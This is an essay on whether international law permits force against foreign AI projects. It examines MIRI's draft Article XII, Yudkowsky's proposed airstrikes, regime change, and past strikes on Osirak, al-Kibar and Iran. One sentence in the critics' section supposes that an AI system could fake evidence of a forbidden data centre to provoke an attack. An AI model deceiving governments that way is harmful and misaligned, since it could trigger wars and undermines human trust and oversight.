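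The executive council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond as it would to a state that breaks the AI rules, by demanding more monitoring, taking away AI hardware, calling for sanctions or recommending Protective Actions. These remedies suit a state with an illegal data centre much better than one that has bombed the wrong building. The article also does not require the attacker to repair or pay for the damage. Under general law, State A would owe reparation for an unlawful strike, but if the treaty made the strike lawful, people who lost their homes to a stray missile might have no claim.

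### How the versions differ

Scher and colleagues reprinted Article XII almost unchanged in an appendix to their November 2025 report. But they replaced much of the institution around it, which changes how the article would work.

| | Web draft, September 2025 | Report, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council | The United States and China, perhaps others later |
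| How the council decides | Majority vote in most matters | Consensus |
| Who confirms that the threat is over | The treaty's agency | "The coalition" |
| What follows the review of a strike | A report to the conference of all parties | No report |
| Wording of the attacker's duties | "Shall" | Mostly the present tense |

Under the web draft, eight of 15 votes would be enough to condemn an American strike, and no state has a veto. The voting rules do not stop the attacker from voting on its own case, but it would have only one vote. In the later version the council acts "by unanimous consensus", as MIRI's *Summary* puts it, so it could not find fault with an American or Chinese strike unless the attacker agreed. Other parties would not receive a report. The Security Council has the same weakness, but with five states holding vetoes instead of two.

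Treaty drafters normally use "shall" for binding duties, and American government lawyers avoid it in documents that are not meant to bind. The loss of the word may be only a matter of style, but it could also mean that the agreement is only a political commitment. That would be a poor basis for claiming that State B had consented to an attack.

Some of the remaining differences look accidental. In one copy of the web text, *Article XII* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, an agency called "AIAI" confirms that the threat has ended. "AIAI" is probably an earlier name for the treaty's agency. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in July 2026 refers readers to the full report for the appendices.

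### Consent in advance

Supporters of such a clause can cite the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. Germany had promised in the Treaty of Versailles to keep the Kiel Canal open, but argued that its sovereignty allowed it to close the canal to a ship carrying munitions to Poland. The Permanent Court of International Justice replied that making binding promises is itself an exercise of sovereignty. Supporters can argue that if State B may invite foreign troops today, it may also promise today to admit them later.

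The difficulty comes if State B objects when force is about to be used, because a government can normally withdraw its invitation to foreign troops. Withdrawing it would break the treaty, but states may not normally use force to punish a breach of treaty.

MIRI's draft also makes the consent almost impossible to take back. A state must give 12 months' notice to leave, and during that time the other parties may take steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. After it leaves, it is still subject to Article XII, which also covers non-parties. Many lawyers would regard this as a permanent surrender of the Charter's protection. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm when states conclude it. Lawyers disagree about whether advance consent removes that conflict or is itself void.

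The best-known clause of this kind is Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act, adopted in 2000, which gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. The Union's Assembly, in which every member state has a seat, must first decide to intervene. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where hundreds of people had died in political violence, and threatened to ask the Assembly to invoke Article 4(h) if the government refused. Burundi's president said his people would fight the troops. In January 2016 the Assembly decided not to send them without his consent, and the Union has never used the article.

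Even if the Assembly had voted to intervene, the African Union would probably also have needed the Security Council's authorisation, because Article 53 of the UN Charter forbids regional organisations from taking enforcement action without it. Some African Union documents suggest that the Council could authorise action afterwards in urgent cases, but the Charter does not provide for that.

The Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus is closer to MIRI's draft, because it lets one state act alone. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new republic's independence and constitution. Each reserved the right to take action with the "sole aim" of restoring the settlement if the three could not agree on a joint response to a breach. In July 1974 officers backed by Greece's military government overthrew the Cypriot president, Archbishop Makarios. Turkey invaded five days later and cited the treaty.

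The coup collapsed within days, and Turkey could have claimed that it had achieved the treaty's aim, but its forces advanced again in August until they held more than a third of the island. Turkish troops are still there. Cyprus had argued since the 1960s that "action" did not include armed force, and that the Charter would prevail if it did. On the day of the invasion, the Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention, but it did not rule on the treaty's meaning.

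MIRI's article has better safeguards than the Cyprus treaty, especially the public conditions for stopping and the review. But the Cyprus treaty also limited the guarantors to a single aim, and that limit did not stop Turkey once its army was on the island. A narrower clause would be easier to defend in law. For example, State B could agree that other parties may seize or destroy chips at sites it has listed, after an inspection and a vote by a council in which State A has no veto.

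### States that never sign

Signatories cannot consent on behalf of other states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. MIRI's article nevertheless covers any state or other actor, "whether a Party or a non-Party", that acts "in violation of" the treaty, although a state that never joined cannot violate it. If State B stayed out, its legal position would not change, however many governments signed.

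A government outside a treaty can voluntarily accept its obligations, and the commentary in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies suggests this approach for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under an arrangement that also involves the United States. That arrangement depends on Taiwan's consent, so it offers little guidance on dealing with a government that refuses.

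A treaty can also lead to a rule of customary law that binds states outside the treaty, although a state that objected persistently from the start is normally exempt. Even a widely accepted ban on training superintelligence would not imply a right to bomb those who broke it, because outlawing conduct does not by itself authorise force against it.

The signatories cannot avoid the problem by declaring, as the first paragraph of Article XII does, that self-defence covers the development of superintelligence. UN members could settle the meaning of Article 51 if they all agreed, but a treaty among some of them cannot change the rights of the others. Article 103 of the Charter gives members' Charter duties priority over their duties under any other treaty.

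MIRI describes Article XII in one place as acknowledging a right that states already have and in another as authorising them to act. Neither description helps State A justify a strike on a state outside the treaty. State A would not need the treaty if self-defence already permitted the strike, and the treaty could not make the strike lawful otherwise.

The draft could also give other signatories conflicting duties. They must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against projects in non-party states. Suppose State A wanted to strike a project in State B and asked one of State B's neighbours for the use of an airbase. If the strike was unlawful, the neighbour would share responsibility by helping. The General Assembly's definition of aggression also includes letting another state use one's territory for an attack. In that case, the Charter would oblige the neighbour to refuse.

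Only the Security Council could authorise force against a non-party that had neither consented nor attacked anyone. The Chemical Weapons Convention already relies on the Council for serious cases, and according to the drafters' commentary, their own council could refer cases to the UN in the same way. For example, Syria joined the convention in September 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. The Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical weapons and announced that it would impose measures if Syria disobeyed, but the use of force would have required a further resolution.

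If the five permanent members agreed that a data centre had to be destroyed, they would need only four more votes in the Security Council to make the attack lawful. Article XII would matter most when the permanent members disagreed and one state wanted to act anyway, but that is also when the legal basis for using force under it is weakest.

The historical examples in the drafters' commentary do not fill this gap. They include UN sanctions on Iran, Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025, and Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998. Only the sanctions had the Council's clear approval, and they involved no force. The commentary also cites Chapter VII of the Charter as a rule that lets states protect their own security, but the power to order military action under that chapter belongs to the Council.

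### Yudkowsky's airstrikes and their critics

Yudkowsky popularised the idea of enforcing an AI ban with airstrikes in a March 2023 article for *Time*. He called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be ready to enforce it even in countries outside the agreement. He added that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent such runs.

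Yudkowsky returned to the subject after someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he distinguishes violence by individuals from lawful force, which comes from a few known sources and which people can predict and avoid. He also argues that individual violence could not stop superintelligence. If one company closed, others would buy its chips, and a ban in one country would leave data centres in others, so he concludes that only a rule that applies everywhere could work.

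He says that if North Korea, for example, built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, the United States and China should warn it to shut the site down or lose it to conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with its roughly 50 nuclear bombs, but he would take that risk. He rejects any use of nuclear weapons against a data centre. He defends blunt language because, he says, wars often start when one side misreads a warning.

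His distinction works well inside a country, where a legislature makes rules for people under its authority, but less well between states. The United States and China have no authority to legislate for North Korea, so an airstrike there could be entirely predictable and still illegal. The warning could also be illegal, as a threat of force. Yudkowsky's historical example supports him less than he thinks, because plain wording does not help if the other side thinks it is a bluff. He suggests that Hitler misread polite British messages about Poland in 1939, but Britain had publicly guaranteed Poland's independence, and Hitler's foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, had assured him that Britain would not fight.

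Some critics reply that international law cannot restrain powerful states at all. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders and invaded in 2022. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty banning them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built a nuclear bomb. These critics fear that careful countries would obey an AI treaty while ruthless ones continued development in secret.

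The examples show that treaties can fail, but not that they are useless. North Korea first tested a bomb 21 years after it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a delay that long in AI development could be very valuable. The criticism applies more strongly to Article XII, which permits attacks, than to the AI treaty's limits on training. A great power that ignores law when it is inconvenient would readily use the permission to attack and might ignore the duty to stop.

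Others accuse Yudkowsky of nuclear brinkmanship. They ask readers to imagine China telling the United States to close its AI laboratories within six months or see them bombed. American leaders would probably assume China was bluffing, and would fear that giving in would invite further demands. They might hide their data centres and speed up their research. China would then have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller. Critics add that a hostile government, or an AI system itself, could fake evidence of a forbidden data centre to provoke an attack.

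Defenders answer that Yudkowsky wants the great powers to make the threat together, after diplomacy has failed. This is a good answer if the target is a small state with no nuclear weapons. It is much weaker for North Korea, and it fails if China or the United States breaks the agreement.

People disagree about such strikes partly because they estimate the risks differently. Suppose that a strike on a nuclear-armed country carried a 1 per cent risk of a war that would kill 2 billion people, which amounts to 20 million expected deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths among people now alive, the strike would have to lower the chance that all 8.2 billion die by about a quarter of a percentage point. Someone who expects almost any unmonitored data centre to end in extinction will think that easy to achieve, while someone who puts the danger from one site at one in 10,000 will not. The size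 of the reduction also depends on whether copies of the model survive and whether another site takes over, so even people who agree about the overall danger of AI can disagree about a particular strike.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) finds shortcomings in the usual comparison between the proposed agreement and non-proliferation treaties. It compares the agreement instead to a defensive military coalition, citing former rivals and enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. The coalition comparison helps explain why the United States and China might cooperate despite their distrust, but it does not give them a legal ground for attacking outsiders. NATO's founding treaty of 1949, for example, obliges members to help one another after an armed attack and relies expressly on Article 51, but it does not let them bomb a non-member for building a dangerous weapon. States that could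 not lawfully attack State B individually do not gain a right to do so by forming an alliance.

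## How the aim changes the law: limited protection and regime change

MIRI's Article XII would let a state attack an AI project but forbid it to use the attack as a pretext for regime change, meaning the removal of another state's government or leaders by outside force. Under existing law, aiming only to destroy a data centre does not make an attack lawful, but the aim does affect how much force a state may use once it has a legal ground, whether its leaders risk prosecution, and whose approval they need at home.

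### A narrow operation without a legal ground

The Royal Navy's return to the Corfu Channel in November 1946 was a very limited military operation. Its ships cut 22 mines loose in Albanian waters, but took no territory and left Albania's government alone. Britain cited this restraint at the ICJ, arguing that the operation had threatened neither Albania's territorial integrity nor its political independence, both of which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects by name. It also claimed a right to intervene to secure evidence and a right of self-help.

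In *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), the judges of the International Court of Justice found unanimously against Britain and rejected both rights it claimed, though they did not discuss Article 2(4). They called the supposed right of intervention "the manifestation of a policy of force" and warned that only the most powerful states could use it. The same would be true of a right to intervene against AI projects, since few governments could find and destroy a foreign data centre.

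Britain's aim did matter when the judges decided the remedy. They accepted that the navy had not been trying to put political pressure on Albania, and treated Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances. They considered a public declaration of the violation enough satisfaction for Albania.

The American lawyer Julian Ku, quoted in Just Security, complains that the law classes every strike as lawful or unlawful and barely distinguishes between very different uses of force. He is right that a court first asks whether a strike was lawful, but the remedy and other governments' reactions also depend on the kind of force used. State A could expect a milder response to a night raid on a data hall than to an invasion, although both would be illegal.

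### How much force self-defence allows

Suppose State A has a right of self-defence because State B's army has used an AI system to shut down State A's power grid and kill hospital patients. State A's response must still be necessary and proportionate. Lawyers measure proportionality in two ways.

One way is to compare the response with the attack, as the ICJ did in *Oil Platforms*. A mine had badly damaged an American warship without sinking it or killing anyone, and American forces responded by attacking oil platforms, two frigates and other vessels. The Court held that this operation as a whole was disproportionate to the mining of one ship.

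The other way is to ask how much force would end the attack and prevent the next one. Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who advised the International Law Commission, wrote in 1980 that a state may need more force to repel an attack than the attacker used. This test makes better sense for a state that suffers a long series of small attacks, since it would otherwise have to match each one for as long as the attacks continued. But it also allows much larger wars.

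The US government relied on the second test to defend Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, argued in *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) that a state facing a continuing threat may use force "sufficient to decisively end the conflict". He added that a state already in an armed conflict need not keep reassessing whether its force is necessary and proportionate.

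A critique in Just Security called the statement "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". Rubinstein's second claim is the more dangerous one because, if it were right, State A could begin with a lawful strike on one data centre and then advance to State B's capital without having to justify the escalation.

The second test still sets limits. Uganda claimed in the Congo case that it was defending itself against cross-border raids, but its troops had seized airports and towns hundreds of kilometres inside Congo. The ICJ said in 2005 that this seemed neither proportionate to the raids nor necessary to stop them.

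Removing a government could meet the second test if it would otherwise keep attacking or helping the attackers, and nothing less would stop it. The best example is Afghanistan in 2001. Al-Qaeda had killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September, and the Taliban, who controlled most of the country, had sheltered the group for years and refused to hand over its leader, Osama bin Laden. The Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in general terms. When the bombing began on 7 October, the United States told the Council that it was attacking al-Qaeda's camps and the Taliban's military installations to prevent further attacks.

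The Taliban lost Kabul five weeks later. The Council then supported Afghan efforts to replace them, and few governments called the operation illegal. But the United States had not claimed a general right to overthrow governments that shelter terrorists. The Taliban were also unusually isolated. Only three states had ever recognised them as Afghanistan's government, and their opponents held the country's seat at the UN. The operation is therefore a weak precedent for removing a widely recognised government that has only declined to inspect a company.

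### What a Security Council mandate covers

The Security Council can authorise the removal of a government. In July 1994 it allowed states to use "all necessary means" to make Haiti's military rulers leave and to restore the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. Cases are harder when the Council authorises force for another purpose and the states using it decide that they cannot achieve that purpose while the government survives.

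Resolution 1973 on Libya led to the best-known dispute of this kind. In March 2011, as Muammar Gaddafi's forces approached the rebel city of Benghazi, the Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and populated areas under threat of attack. It also demanded a ceasefire and ruled out a foreign occupation force.

In April the American, British and French leaders wrote in a joint newspaper article that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force. They also said that NATO must continue its operations as long as he was in power, because forces under his command would keep threatening civilians. Russia, China and South Africa accused NATO of exceeding the mandate. They had a good point about the later months, when NATO was still bombing Gaddafi's forces as the rebels attacked towns he held. The civilians most at risk there were often in the rebels' path.

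The resolution did not mention overthrow, although the Haitian precedent shows that the Council could have authorised it. The better view is that NATO could attack forces that threatened civilians, even if this weakened Gaddafi, but could not make his removal an aim in itself. Several Western governments disagreed, and no court has decided the question.

Leaders have sometimes read a mandate more narrowly. The Council authorised force in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. The American-led coalition stopped soon after freeing Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush and his adviser Brent Scowcroft later wrote that occupying Iraq would have exceeded the mandate.

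If State A sought a Security Council resolution against the site in State B, other members would remember Libya. Russia cited Libya in October 2011, when Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria. State A might win more votes with a text that named the site, authorised only the removal or destruction of its chips, and expired after 30 days unless the Council renewed it.

### Non-intervention and self-determination

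The rule against coercing another state also protects its choice of political system. In *Nicaragua* the ICJ held that American support for the contras broke this rule. The Court found it unnecessary to decide whether the United States had wanted to overthrow Nicaragua's government or only to change its policies, because coercion for either purpose was unlawful. State A therefore could not avoid the rule by saying that it wanted only to change State B's AI policy.

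Removing the government also affects the population's right to decide its own political status, known as self-determination. Supporters of regime change answer that a dictatorship has already taken that choice away. This is a strong moral argument against the dictator, but it does not give a foreign government the right to choose his successor.

The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes forcible regime change as a separate violation of a peremptory norm. The International Law Commission's list of such norms includes the ban on aggression and the right of self-determination but does not name regime change. This makes little practical difference, because an overthrow without a legal basis will normally violate both of those norms.

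### The crime of aggression

A government's aim can also affect whether its leaders commit a crime. Article 8 *bis* of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, defines the crime of aggression. It covers people who can control or direct a state's political or military action, and who plan or carry out an act of aggression that by its character, gravity and scale is a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter. The states that negotiated the definition agreed in 2010 that none of these three factors is enough on its own to make a violation manifest.

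If State A bombed the data centre on one night only, the act would fall within the General Assembly's definition of aggression. Its character would be hard to defend, because State A has no plausible legal ground. But its gravity and scale might be too small for the crime of aggression, especially if nobody died. An invasion to replace State B's government would probably meet the conditions of character, gravity and scale.

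*Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026) places the threshold for the crime of aggression at large operations comparable to a war. That is a sensible guide, although the Rome Statute sets no number of troops or deaths. D'Alessandra also notes that no international court has tried anyone for aggression since the Nuremberg and Tokyo tribunals. The International Criminal Court cannot try nationals of non-member states, such as the United States and China, for this crime unless the Security Council refers the case, and both countries can veto a referral.

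### Approval at home

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose advice the executive branch treats as binding, think the president may order smaller operations without Congress's approval. They ask whether an operation serves important national interests and whether its expected "nature, scope and duration" would make it a war. According to Just Security, they usually reserve the word "war" for "prolonged and substantial military engagements" that put American troops at significant risk. The courts have never endorsed this test, which the OLC developed from its 1994 opinion on Haiti.

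The closest precedent for a raid on a data centre is the OLC's opinion on the American strikes of April 2018 against three Syrian chemical-weapons facilities. As Just Security reported, the lawyers found those strikes too limited to be a war. They gave weight to the military's plans to reduce casualties and avoid escalation. If State A were the United States, its president could probably get similar advice for a single night of bombing.

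Regime change should be harder to approve, because OLC lawyers have previously treated the absence of that aim as a sign that an operation is not a war. In December 2025, however, they cleared the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which American forces carried out on 3 January 2026. They wrote that it would "not rise to the level of war in the constitutional sense", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lawyers blessed US operation to remove Maduro from power* (2026).

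Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Theory of Constitutional War Powers* describes how the lawyers reached that conclusion. The Venezuelan plan involved ground troops and preparatory bombing, with up to 75 anti-aircraft sites along the approach, and the lawyers called regime change "inevitable". They had relied partly on the absence of bombing in the Haitian case and of ground troops in a 2011 opinion on Libya, but the Venezuelan operation had both. They left open whether it would violate international law.

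The lawyers found the risk of a longer war the hardest part. They discounted it because officials assured them there was no contingency plan for heavy American losses or for unrest in Venezuela. Just Security points out that this reasoning gives officials an incentive not to plan. A lack of planning would be especially harmful in an operation against an AI project, because if State B's government collapsed and State A had no plan for securing the site, anyone could take the chips or a copy of the model.

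The administration had not released a similar opinion on the 2026 war against Iran when the war began. Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux*, contrasts the war with the June 2025 strikes on three nuclear facilities. He thinks the larger campaign tests the limits of even the executive branch's broad view of presidential power.

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities and withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. The president can extend this to 90 days in some circumstances. A raid on one site would end long before the limit, but a campaign to replace a government might exceed it.

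Presidents have also found ways around the limit. In 2011 Barack Obama's administration argued that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the resolution. On 1 May 2026, the deadline for the Iran war, the White House told Congress that hostilities had ended with a ceasefire on 7 April. Just Security disputed this because American military operations were continuing.

Germany ties approval more closely to the aim. Its government must normally ask parliament before it sends armed forces into combat, and the request must set out the mission, the area, the maximum number of troops and the duration. If State A had such a law, a commander with approval to destroy a data centre could not march on State B's capital without a new vote.

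### If State B's rulers promise to rebuild

Suppose State A has a right of self-defence and destroys State B's chips. State B's rulers then announce that they will build a bigger site underground. Their engineers are still alive, and they have ordered new hardware. State A can expect to bomb a better-protected site every year or two until one attack fails. Supporters of regime change would say that a limited aim is futile in this case, and that fewer people would die if State A removed the rulers now than if it waited.

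Rubinstein also wrote of futility when he defended an early strike, arguing that a state cannot be required to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch. To justify regime change, State A would also have to show that early strikes would not be enough. Just Security discusses an even broader claim, that ordinary legal rules cannot stop states from protecting themselves against existential threats.

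The futility argument depends on the next government stopping the project. A successor might want advanced AI just as much, particularly after an invasion had shown how weak the country was without it. The engineers could also escape with the weights while State A's army fought its way to the capital. If regime change would not end the danger, it is no more necessary for self-defence than the failed strike.

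State A would also have to rule out every option between one strike and an overthrow, including repeated strikes, an arms embargo and a settlement with inspections. Suppose each strike killed 20 people and delayed the project by a year. Ten years of strikes would kill 200 people, while an invasion could kill tens of thousands. Later strikes would probably be harder and deadlier, but the difference is large enough that State A should need more than a forecast to prove its case.

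A limited aim also gives State B's rulers a reason to comply, since they may agree to give up the chips if that lets them stay in power. If State A intends to remove them whatever they do, they might as well finish the model and use it. Their promise to rebuild is poor evidence of what they intend, because leaders who have just been bombed need to sound defiant. Orders for chips and new construction would be much better evidence.

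The futility argument is strongest against a government that has itself attacked with AI, has rebuilt after earlier strikes, and has refused a settlement that would leave it in power. Without an armed attack, the argument has no legal force, because futility can affect only how much force State A may use once it has a right of self-defence.

### Signs that the aim has widened

Governments rarely announce that a limited operation has become regime change. Outsiders can compare the original aim with what the attacker then does:

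- **It attacks political leaders.** An Israeli strike, supported by American intelligence, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the 2026 war. D'Alessandra reports that Israel later hit a building where officials were meeting to choose his successor. A leader who commands the armed forces can be a lawful target in war, so the first strike is ambiguous. The second is much stronger evidence of a political aim.
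- **It adds conditions for stopping.** State A might first demand the chips, then the dismissal of ministers, then elections. The American aims in Iran included destroying missiles, the navy and "other security infrastructure", a category with no obvious end.
- **It calls on the population to rise.** President Trump urged Iranians to "take over your government". Such appeals are not conclusive, however. In February 1991 Bush called on Iraqis to force Saddam Hussein aside, but the coalition did not help the uprisings that followed.
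- **It bombs places unrelated to the project**, such as police stations, party offices or the state broadcaster.
- **It arms opposition groups or chooses a successor.** Either is hard to explain if the only aim is to destroy chips.

In March 2026 D'Alessandra doubted that regime change was the main American aim in Iran. She pointed out that American strikes had mostly hit military targets, that Trump was willing to work with someone from inside the regime, and that air power alone seldom topples a government. The choice of targets is useful evidence of a state's aim, but reliance on air power is much weaker evidence, because a government can want regime change without having a realistic plan for it.

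American officials also denied that capturing Maduro was regime change, arguing that most of Venezuela's government stayed in place, according to CNN's account on KEYT. That definition is too narrow, because foreign troops who remove a president make a decision that belongs to the country's people, even if the ministers keep their jobs.

### The two aims in the example case

State A has no legal ground for either operation against the company in State B. If it destroyed the chips in one night and stopped, it would violate the Charter and owe reparation, but its leaders would probably not have committed the crime of aggression. If it overthrew State B's government, its leaders probably would have committed that crime, and State A would also have violated the population's right to choose its own government. State A could hardly argue that the overthrow was necessary, because State B's government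 does not run the project and could still close it.

If State B's army had attacked State A with the model, State A could lawfully strike the machines carrying out the attack and the units directing it, provided no milder measure would work. It could consider removing the government only if State B's leaders kept attacking and neither further strikes nor a settlement would stop them. Before the first strike, State A should write down its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, so that its own legislature and other governments can tell whether the aim changes.

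## What limited strikes and regime change have achieved in practice

Bombing a data centre breaks fewer rules than overthrowing a government, but State A also needs to know whether either would stop the project for long. The best evidence comes from past bombings of nuclear programmes and from cases where foreign forces removed a ruler.

The most useful measure of an attack is how much later the programme reaches its goal as a result. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the attack, so historians still disagree about the effect of Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor.

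### Osirak and the programme that followed

Israel attacked Osirak to destroy one Iraqi reactor before it started up. Eight F-16s destroyed it in about two minutes, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. France never rebuilt the reactor.

*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that the Osirak raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but also forced it to use a harder and slower method. Instead of making plutonium in a reactor, Iraqi scientists tried to enrich uranium at sites they could hide. By a widely cited count, the programme grew from about 400 people to about 7,000. It was very inefficient, yet ten years after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

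Her account also makes the original threat look smaller. As The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarises it, Iraq's nuclear work was drifting in 1981, and the reactor was poorly designed for a weapons programme. If Iraq had tried to make plutonium there illegally, it would probably have lost its foreign fuel supply.

Defenders of the raid reply that Saddam Hussein would have wanted a bomb anyway, and that without the raid he might have had one when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli air force's commander in 1991 for making the American task easier. The defenders' argument about Saddam's character is reasonable, but it assumes that Iraq would have pursued a bomb just as hard with an intact reactor under inspection. The raid certainly delayed the plutonium route, but whether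 it delayed an Iraqi bomb is much less certain.

It also made the programme harder to see. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later found more than 20.

### The inspectors in Iraq and Operation Desert Fox

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and kept sanctions in place to make it comply. Iraq cheated from the start. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors tried to photograph trucks carrying enrichment equipment, and until 1995 it denied having made biological weapons.

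The inspectors still achieved far more than the bombing had. Over seven years they supervised the destruction of 48 missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. They also blew up the main site for designing a nuclear weapon and removed Iraq's highly enriched uranium. But they had the backing of a military victory and severe sanctions, so their success does not show what they could have done by persuasion alone.

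Iraq obstructed the weapons inspectors again in 1998. They left in mid-December, and within hours the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox to weaken Iraq's weapons programmes and its ability to threaten its neighbours. In four days the two countries attacked about 100 targets with bombs and more than 400 cruise missiles. The Pentagon estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by one or two years.

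The bombing could set back little else, because Iraq had no active nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme by then, as the Iraq Survey Group later found. Some American officials later argued that the bombing had shaken the regime more than they realised at the time. But it also contributed to the mistake of 2003, because the inspectors stayed out for almost four years and Western governments relied on informants and guesswork instead.

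### Syria's reactor at al-Kibar

Israel had a narrow aim again in September 2007, when its aircraft destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar in one night. Syria cleared away the ruins and put up another building on the site. There is no public evidence that it tried to replace the reactor in the 19 years to December 2026.

No other strike on a nuclear programme has had such a good result, partly because of the target. Al-Kibar was Syria's only reactor suited to making plutonium for a bomb, and Syria could not easily replace the building or the expertise without foreign help. Israel's silence also let President Bashar al-Assad avoid a public humiliation that he might have felt obliged to avenge.

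The raid should not get credit for all 19 years, however, because the civil war that broke out in 2011 would probably have stopped the work anyway. The Islamic State group later controlled much of the surrounding province, and many people were glad in hindsight that it had not found a reactor there.

### Iran in June 2025

Israel and the United States faced a much larger programme in Iran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said he wanted to "eliminate" it, though Israel had no bombs that could reach the deepest sites. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) suggests that he was trying to draw in the United States. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. The United States then dropped its largest conventional bomb on the underground enrichment plant at Fordow and hit Natanz and Isfahan with cruise missiles.

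Officials immediately disagreed about how much time the strikes had gained. Davenport collected the early estimates, and the Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* reported a later one in May 2026.

| Who made the estimate | What they said |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A setback of "maybe a few months" |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months" |
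| Tulsi Gabbard, US director of national intelligence, June 2025 | Rebuilding the three sites would take "years" |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | A setback of "many years" |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | A setback of one to two years |
| US intelligence agencies, reported in May 2026 | Time needed to build a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

Some of these estimates are compatible because they measure different things. Iran could need years to rebuild Fordow and still be able to make a bomb within months, if it had kept enough enriched uranium and had a small plant to finish enriching it. The estimate from May 2026 is the most useful because it measures the time to a weapon. It implies that the strikes added three to nine months to that time. But the estimate starts from a decision to build a bomb, and neither attacker had presented intelligence that Iran had made one.

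The attackers also lost information about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's parliament banned cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could not find out what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for some ten bombs if enriched further. In November 2026 the agency still could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Its inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and seventeen months later they still did not know exactly where the plant was.

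### What researchers conclude from the strikes

Attacks on nuclear facilities are relatively rare, as Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, so researchers have few cases to compare. In a 2010 statistical study, Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, foreign nuclear programmes between 1941 and 2000. This was more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if their interests diverged, and if the state with the programme was highly autocratic.

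Attackers tend to choose governments that have strong reasons to want a bomb. If such a government rebuilds after a raid, the raid may have hardened its resolve, or the government may have been determined to get a bomb from the start. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation and found that past attacks had been modestly successful at best.

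The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that a raid may halt a programme temporarily but can also drive it underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq after 1981 fits that warning well, and Iran may too. Syria does not, probably because so little of its programme was left to hide.

### Iraq and Libya after their rulers fell

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 aimed to disarm the country and remove Saddam Hussein. American troops reached central Baghdad in three weeks. The invasion did not delay Iraq's nuclear programme, because Iraq had ended it 12 years earlier.

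The occupiers also lost control of dangerous material that had been under guard or seal. At the Tuwaitha nuclear complex, looters emptied uranium out of barrels so they could store water in them. More than 300 tonnes of powerful explosives under IAEA seal disappeared from another site. In May the American administrator dissolved the Iraqi army, and hundreds of thousands of trained men lost their jobs. By the time American troops left in December 2011, more than 100,000 civilians had died violently, according to Iraq Body Count, which records documented deaths. American troops returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State group.

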